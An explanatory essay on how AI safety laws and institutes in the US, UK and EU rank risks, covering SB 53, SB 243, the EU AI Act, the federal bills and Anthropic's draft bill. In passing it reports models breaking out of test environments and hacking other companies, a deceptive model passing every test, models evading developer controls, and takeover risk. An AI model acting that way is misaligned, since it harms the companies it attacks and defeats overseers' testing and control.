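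In June 2025, four months after Britain changed its institute, the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Governance Handbook describes a shift towards standards, national security and competitiveness. In its announcement, the department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems.

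In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that DeepSeek's models performed worse, were easier to hijack and repeated more Communist Party narratives. Nobody had asked CAISI for comparable figures on whether American models treat job applicants fairly, so officials had none from it.

### How tests decide what gets tested next

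A remit can reasonably refer to "demonstrable" risks, but a risk becomes demonstrable largely because someone funds the work to demonstrate it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten possible dangers each have a 20% chance of being real, and an institute has the money to test for three. Perfect tests would find 0.6 real dangers on average. The seven untested dangers would include another 1.4 real ones on average, and each of the seven would still have a 20% chance of being real.

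A government that acts only when a danger is more likely than not to be real will miss all the untested dangers, which make up 70% of the real ones. When the institute asks for money the next year, its strongest case is for the danger it has confirmed, and it already has the staff and the test for that one. The seven others look as speculative as before, so they go unfunded again.

Cybersecurity has benefited from this process. The British institute's report found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Ministers can act on a trend like that, and such evidence also influences legislators. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan said she backed a federal AI bill because of the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

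Tests can also lower a risk's rank. In one trial, novices with chatbots did no better at core virology tasks than novices without them, which gave sceptics their best evidence against ranking AI-assisted bioweapons first. A harm that nobody has studied remains uncertain, so its rank depends on whether the ranking rule is precautionary.

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's platform, announced in July 2026, grades models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds. Keeping the test data secret is sensible because developers can't train their models on the answers. But even if choosing the areas is a small technical decision, it will influence which weaknesses companies fix, because only the graded ones will embarrass them.

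Legislators can also wrongly assume that tests exist. In a June critique of a blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods nobody has developed yet. If a law requires such tests anyway, companies will probably run whatever tests exist, and the risks those tests cover will get most of the attention.

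One option is to require that evidence be collected first. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors without people. Legislators could support it without believing that self-improvement is dangerous. A similar bill on inequality might have a statistics agency track wages in the occupations that use AI most, so that in five years the empty cell in the invented table would have at least a rough figure.

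### Laws with a threshold and laws without one

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, both focus on catastrophic risk. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. California normally allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York allows 72 hours. Neither law lets the state block a model.

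The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by how they are used. A system that screens job applicants, scores borrowers, marks exams or helps the police generally counts as high-risk, even if the technology is simple and nobody has shown that it could cause mass casualties. Its provider must check the data, keep records, make human oversight possible and manage the risks before selling the system.

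The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. The European Parliament and the member states then backed fixed dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

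Duties for general-purpose models, including the extra ones for models with systemic risk, have applied since August 2025. Under the later dates, Europe would therefore regulate the largest risks of the most advanced models more than two years before it regulated automated hiring. This order could arise without anyone deciding that hiring mattered less, because a code of practice for a handful of developers was ready in time and standards for thousands of companies in dozens of industries were not. The effect on a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2027 is the same either way.

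### One child and one chatbot

California's legislature passed SB 243 in the same month as SB 53. It regulates companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. The law followed lawsuits by parents whose children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the companion is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

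| | SB 53 (RAISE is similar) | EU high-risk rules | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A very large model | A listed use, such as hiring | A chatbot that acts as a companion |
| Size of harm in question | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | No minimum | No minimum |
| Main duties | Publish a framework, report incidents | Check data, keep records, allow oversight | Disclose, interrupt, refer to crisis services |
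| Who can enforce it | The state's attorney general | National authorities | Anyone the violation injures |

Who can enforce a law matters as much as the threshold. An injured user can sue under SB 243 for at least $1,000 per violation, so the law can still be enforced if the state government loses interest. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and that office has many other duties.

Most expert rankings would not have put chatbot dependence near the top. The Delphi study ranked overreliance and unsafe use 20th of 24 by severity. Legislators acted on chatbot dependence because the victims were identifiable, their parents could testify, and the remedies were cheap. These factors are poor measures of a risk's total harm, but they are good reasons to expect that a law will help. A ranking by expected benefit per dollar might well have given chatbot dependence the same priority.

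California's SB 53 and SB 243 also produce evidence about the harms they cover. SB 53 sets up reporting of incidents with advanced models. From July 2027, SB 243 will require chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give researchers their first regular count related to a harm that incident databases mostly miss.

The hypothetical fraud triggers none of the duties in the table. Its many small thefts do not meet SB 53's single-incident threshold. Running a scam is not a listed use under the EU's high-risk rules, and the scammers' model is not sold as a companion. The police can still prosecute the scammers, but a developer whose model contributes to $20 billion of damage a year would not have to report it to anyone under these three sets of rules.

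### The bills in Congress

Federal legislators began with almost the same priorities as California. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, as focused on catastrophic risk, like the state laws. The definitions differed in ways that affect ranking. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft did not require the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident. Harm that accumulated over many events might therefore have counted.

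Within weeks, the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act of July, restored the words "single incident", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The act defined a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, and divided developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. The heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

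Spending is a rough measure of risk. It is easy to check, and the companies that spend the most tend to have the most capable models. But the cost of reaching a given capability falls over time. Anthropic (2026) accepts in its June policy framework that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

The July bill also contained an unusual test, in which independent verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the invented model brought benefits of $30 billion a year, it could pass, because its pandemic risk has an expected cost of $20 billion. A regulator with a fixed limit of 0.1% a year would reject the same model. The benefits and the risk also go to different people, and the test as summarised does not require those who benefit to compensate anyone.

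*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on advanced AI that Congress had by early December, none of which was law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk.

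Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check the developers.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would leave the testing to independent organisations. In June, Schiff and a Republican colleague, John Curtis, had introduced a bill on children and chatbots. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) explains that the bill responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. One senator can evidently sponsor bills on both kinds of harm within six months, although the two bills still compete for time in committee and on the floor.

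The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three.

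In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs also bases the case for a law, the SAFE AI Act, on a danger that had already been demonstrated, citing recent events in which companies' models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies.

The timetable of the SAFE AI Act implies a ranking of priorities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. That is half of the three-year period in which Paul Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover. If Christiano is right, the limits on AI research are the most urgent part of the bill, but they would be among the last to take effect.

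The executive branch can move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that in the first week of December, the White House's SI Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

### What the government would have to prove

Anthropic has written a bill too. *Politico* published the confidential draft in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of casualties or damage above the thresholds in SB 53, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the model, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

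Neely argues that such a law depends less on its headline numbers than on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". A little algebra supports this. Let *p* be the probability that a model will cause a disaster if released, *L* the loss from that disaster, and *B* the value that people lose if the government blocks a harmless model. Blocking does less expected damage than releasing when:

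p × L > (1 − p) × B

This means the government should block the model whenever *p* is above B ÷ (B + L). Suppose blocking a harmless model would waste $10 billion.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Block if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 91% |
| $10 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | 9% |
| $2 trillion | 0.5% |

The standard of proof should get lower as the possible disaster gets larger, but a law with one standard for every loss above $1 billion doesn't allow this. A standard of "more likely than not" suits disasters of about $10 billion but is a hundred times too strict for the invented pandemic. By applying it, legislators would in effect treat a $2 trillion loss as no worse than delaying a new chatbot by a few months.

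The word "imminent" adds a second requirement, which is hard to meet because the pandemic's 1% yearly chance is only about 0.08% in any one month. The Commerce Department might not have a convincing case until someone had started using the model to make a pathogen. Blocking the model then might be too late, since the attacker could already have the instructions.

The draft might be less strict than this. It refers to an imminent *risk*, and a judge could decide that even a 1% chance of a pandemic is a risk that exists now. Two judges applying the same sentence could therefore require probabilities that differ by a factor of 50. Legislators could settle the question by stating a probability and a period, as aviation regulators do.

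A high standard of proof also affects which of the risks that pass the headline test get priority, because government lawyers will concentrate on cases they can win. They could show a judge a recording of a model breaking into a copy of a bank's network. They can't run the equivalent experiment for a pandemic, and a deceptive model may behave well in every test. Cyberattacks would probably get the most attention of the three dangers in Anthropic's draft, even if another were worse.

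The proposals differ most when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Proposal | Who decides | When evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Commerce Secretary, with later review in court | The release goes ahead, unless a preliminary finding supports an order of up to 45 days |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary | It depends on the government's standards |
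| MONITOR Act | The licensing authority | The release waits for approval |

The July version of FRONTIER also used the word "imminent", defined as present or impending. But the Secretary could suspend a model before defending the decision at a hearing, where the burden of proof was still on the government. The developer would therefore bear the cost of the delay, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave the public bearing the risk while the court considered the matter.

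*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judges Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned existing proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply and answers that people who circulate a bill show what they would settle for. Anthropic has since promised to revise part of the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

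There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a government that can halt any model on its own authority could use that power to punish a company for criticising it or to help a rival. Licensing can also do harm that goes unnoticed, such as delaying a medical tool by a year. But a court can review an order after the government issues it, as in the July bill, so companies can be protected from abuse without requiring the danger to be nearly certain before the government acts.

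### The case for narrow mandates

Most of these laws and institutions cover a few severe risks and leave the rest to others. Supporters defend the narrow scope as a way to stay focused, as OpenAI does with its short list of tracked risks. In a release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the July bill, supporters praise the bill as targeted, and one argues that applying its duties only to companies with large research budgets spares smaller ones from red tape. A narrow remit also helps a testing institute recruit, since it would be hard to hire a virologist for a body that worked mainly on copyright.

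Another good argument for starting with measurable risks is that they allow clearer rules. A company can tell whether it has crossed 10²⁶ operations, and a court can count 50 victims. A duty to avoid "harm to society" would leave companies guessing what it required, which would favor those with the most lawyers. But the argument gets weaker each year that a government makes no effort to measure other risks.

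Supporters can also point to political agreement. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined many other organisations in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate (ARI, 2026). Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed alongside groups that work on extinction risk. The signatories called binding standards for advanced AI, independent audits and respect for state laws the minimum they would accept, and listed extra protection for children who use chatbots under "other important measures". Several signatories work mainly on present harms but agreed to put those harms second in this letter.

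But agreement has not yet produced a federal law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The parties also agree on subjects other than catastrophe, as the bill by Schiff and Curtis shows, and a legislature that picked its priorities purely by consensus might start with children.

The main objection to a narrow mandate concerns the harms outside it. The July version of FRONTIER dealt with this fairly well on paper, because states would have kept their power to protect minors and to regulate how businesses use AI. Britain similarly leaves bias to its existing data protection and equality regulators. But those regulators mostly investigate a product after someone complains, while the AI Security Institute can test some new models before release. If the equality regulator wants to know whether the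 next model will treat job applicants fairly, it will probably have to wait until employers are using the model.
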